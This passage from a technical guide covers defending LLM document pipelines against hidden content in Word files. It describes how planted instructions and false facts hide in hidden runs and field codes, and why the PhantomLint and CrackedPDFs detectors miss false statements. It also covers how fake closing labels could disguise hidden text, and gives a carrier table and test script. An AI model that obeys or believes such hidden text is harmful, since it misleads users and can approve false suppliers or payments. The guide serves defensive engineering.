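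Cleaning can leave both versions of a text box in place. Oracle's *Microsoft Office Open XML Support* (2013), a technical note on a product called Clean Content, states that all Choice and Fallback blocks survive cleaning and that the product's extracted text contains both. The note is old, but it shows that a cleaned file can still contain contradictory text. Clean Content could also report parts without a valid relationship, but only if the customer turned on a slower check that was off by default.

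Converting the file to PDF also removes some unrendered content. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Malicious email mitigation strategies* calls conversion "highly effective" against malicious attachments. Custom XML and field codes don't appear on a PDF page, but white text can survive in the text layer, and LibreOffice may fetch linked pictures during conversion. To limit the model's input to what the pages show, the next step has to read the page images rather than the text layer.

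Deletion therefore works best as a malware control on the copy that people open. Extraction should start from the original file, because the cleaned copy may be missing the value that Word shows.

### Why filters for instructions miss false facts

A filter for planted instructions has nothing to find in a false statement such as "Harrow Lane Paper is an approved supplier". *PhantomLint* shows where the difficulty lies, because it combines such a filter with a check of the page. It works in three steps:

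1. It splits the document into blocks and compares each with ten typical phrases, such as requests for a favorable review or a job recommendation.
2. For each suspicious block, it renders that area of the page and reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR).
3. It reports suspicious words that are in the extracted text but missing from the image.

The tool compares text with the page only if the text resembles one of ten phrases, so it dismisses ordinary text quickly. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference (0.092%) and found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one. But it never compares a hidden sentence about an approved supplier with the page, because that sentence resembles none of the phrases.

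Running the page comparison on every block would catch the sentence, but it would take longer than the current 68 seconds per paper, which already adds up to almost eight days for 10,000 papers of that length. It would probably also cause more false alarms, since all three came from OCR errors that happened to fall next to suspicious phrases.

*PhantomLint* reads PDF and HTML, so a Word file must first be converted, for example to PDF. If the pipeline extracts text from the original .docx, the text checked in the PDF differs from the text the model receives. `QXCODE`, for example, would be in the model's input but not in the PDF.

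Filters that read only extracted text do poorly even at detecting injected instructions. In *CrackedPDFs*, PromptGuard, a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection, caught about a quarter of the injected files from their text. A detector that also used the PDF's structure caught 971 of 973, but flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. These were one-page PDFs from a generator, so the rates are weak evidence about Word documents. Even so, builders should check whether text is visible before extraction removes the tags.

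### When someone wants the hidden text

Some tasks need content outside the human view, which covers only what a sighted reader sees in the default view. Screen readers read out the alternative text of pictures, so if a blind user asks an assistant about a chart and that text has been dropped, the model has less information than the user. A lawyer reviewing files for a court case may need deleted sentences, comments and superseded values because the page no longer shows them. A researcher may want the title and identifier behind each citation.

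The pipeline can serve these people without mixing the extra text into the document. Liu and colleagues suggest that extracted text should keep a record of its source and role, so that a model can discount what a reader never saw. A simple version uses separate fields:

```json
{
  "document": "Orders arrive on Fridays. QXBODY ...",
  "not_shown_in_word": [
    {"carrier": "hidden run", "part": "word/document.xml",
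     "text": "QXHIDDEN"},
    {"carrier": "field code", "part": "word/document.xml",
     "text": "QUOTE \"QXCODE\""}
  ]
}
```

A JSON library should write this structure because it escapes quotation marks in the text. If the labels were plain words or tags, a document's author could type a false closing label and make the next hidden sentence look like part of the page.

Labels don't make hidden text safe, because a model may ignore them. Liu and colleagues leave building and testing such a scheme to future work. Before relying on labels, a team can put a false price in the second field, ask for the price ten times, and count how often the model gives the false one. The second field should contain only the kind of text the task needs, such as picture descriptions for an accessibility tool, or titles and identifiers without the abstracts for a citation checker. If the task needs none, the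 field should stay empty.

### A decision for each carrier

| Carrier | Pass by default | Pass with a label if the task needs it | Log or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom XML part | the value that a bound control shows | other stored data | log controls whose two copies differ |
| `altChunk` | the imported text, at its anchor | – | stop if the chunk can't be read, and log chunks without an anchor |
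| Alternate content | the branch that Word selects | the other branch, for translators or legal review | log branches that differ and unfamiliar namespaces |
| Field code | the stored result | chosen citation details | log `INCLUDETEXT`, `DDE` and stale `REF` fields |
| Embedded object | the text of the preview picture and the file's name | the inner file, as a separate document with a size limit | log the path and type of each inner file |
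| Remote template or picture | a note where a picture is missing | a copy that someone has fetched and approved | log every address, and block the converter's network access |
| Hidden run | nothing | the text, for legal review | log it |
| Header, footer or note | the text, if Word shows it | – | log unused ones |
| Part that nothing refers to | nothing | the text, for legal review | log its name and contents |

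"Stop" means the pipeline holds the file back and requests a copy saved in Word. A pipeline that approves payments or suppliers should stop, but for low-stakes uses, such as searching old newsletters, a note to the model that a section is missing may be enough.

The defaults apply only if the model has no other access to the file. A coding agent with the original in its working folder may unzip it and read every carrier in the table. The team can give the agent only the rebuilt text, or accept that it will see more and compare its answers with what a person sees when they open the file.

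### An acceptance test for every update

Liu and colleagues propose running a fixed set of test files as a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't altered existing behavior. The script below does this with files from the earlier sections and the marker test's `SHOWN` and `HIDDEN` lists. Each case lists a file, the text that must appear and the text that must not.

```python
CASES = [
    ("markers.docx",    SHOWN, HIDDEN),
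    ("two_prices.docx", ["6.85"], ["4.10"]),
    ("status.docx",     ["approved"], ["rejected"]),
    ("late_fees.docx",  ["start after 30 days"], ["REF term"]),
    ("split_run.docx",  ["QXSPLITRUN"], []),
    ("slide.pptx",      ["QXONE QXTWO QXTHREE QXFOUR"], []),
]

def acceptance(pipeline):
    failures = []
    for path, wanted, unwanted in CASES:
        text = " ".join(pipeline(path).split())
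        failures += [(path, "missing", w) for w in wanted if w not in text]
        failures += [(path, "leaked", u) for u in unwanted if u in text]
    return failures
```

`pipeline` should be the function that the live system calls, with the same settings, and should return only the main document text. Labeled extras need their own test cases. Two more checks have to be done outside the script. The tester's web server log should show no requests during conversion, and the pipeline should refuse an ambiguous archive.

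Like the marker test, this test has to be repeated whenever the extractor or its settings change, and before the renderer is updated. Pinning exact versions prevents a framework from bringing in an update unnoticed. After a major Word update, someone should reopen the files and confirm what the page shows, because the expected results depend on it.

A failed test should block the update until someone decides how to handle it. A missing footer matters as much as a leaked field code. If an update fixes one case and breaks another, the team can keep the old version or handle the broken construct in its own code, but it shouldn't delete the case to make the test pass.
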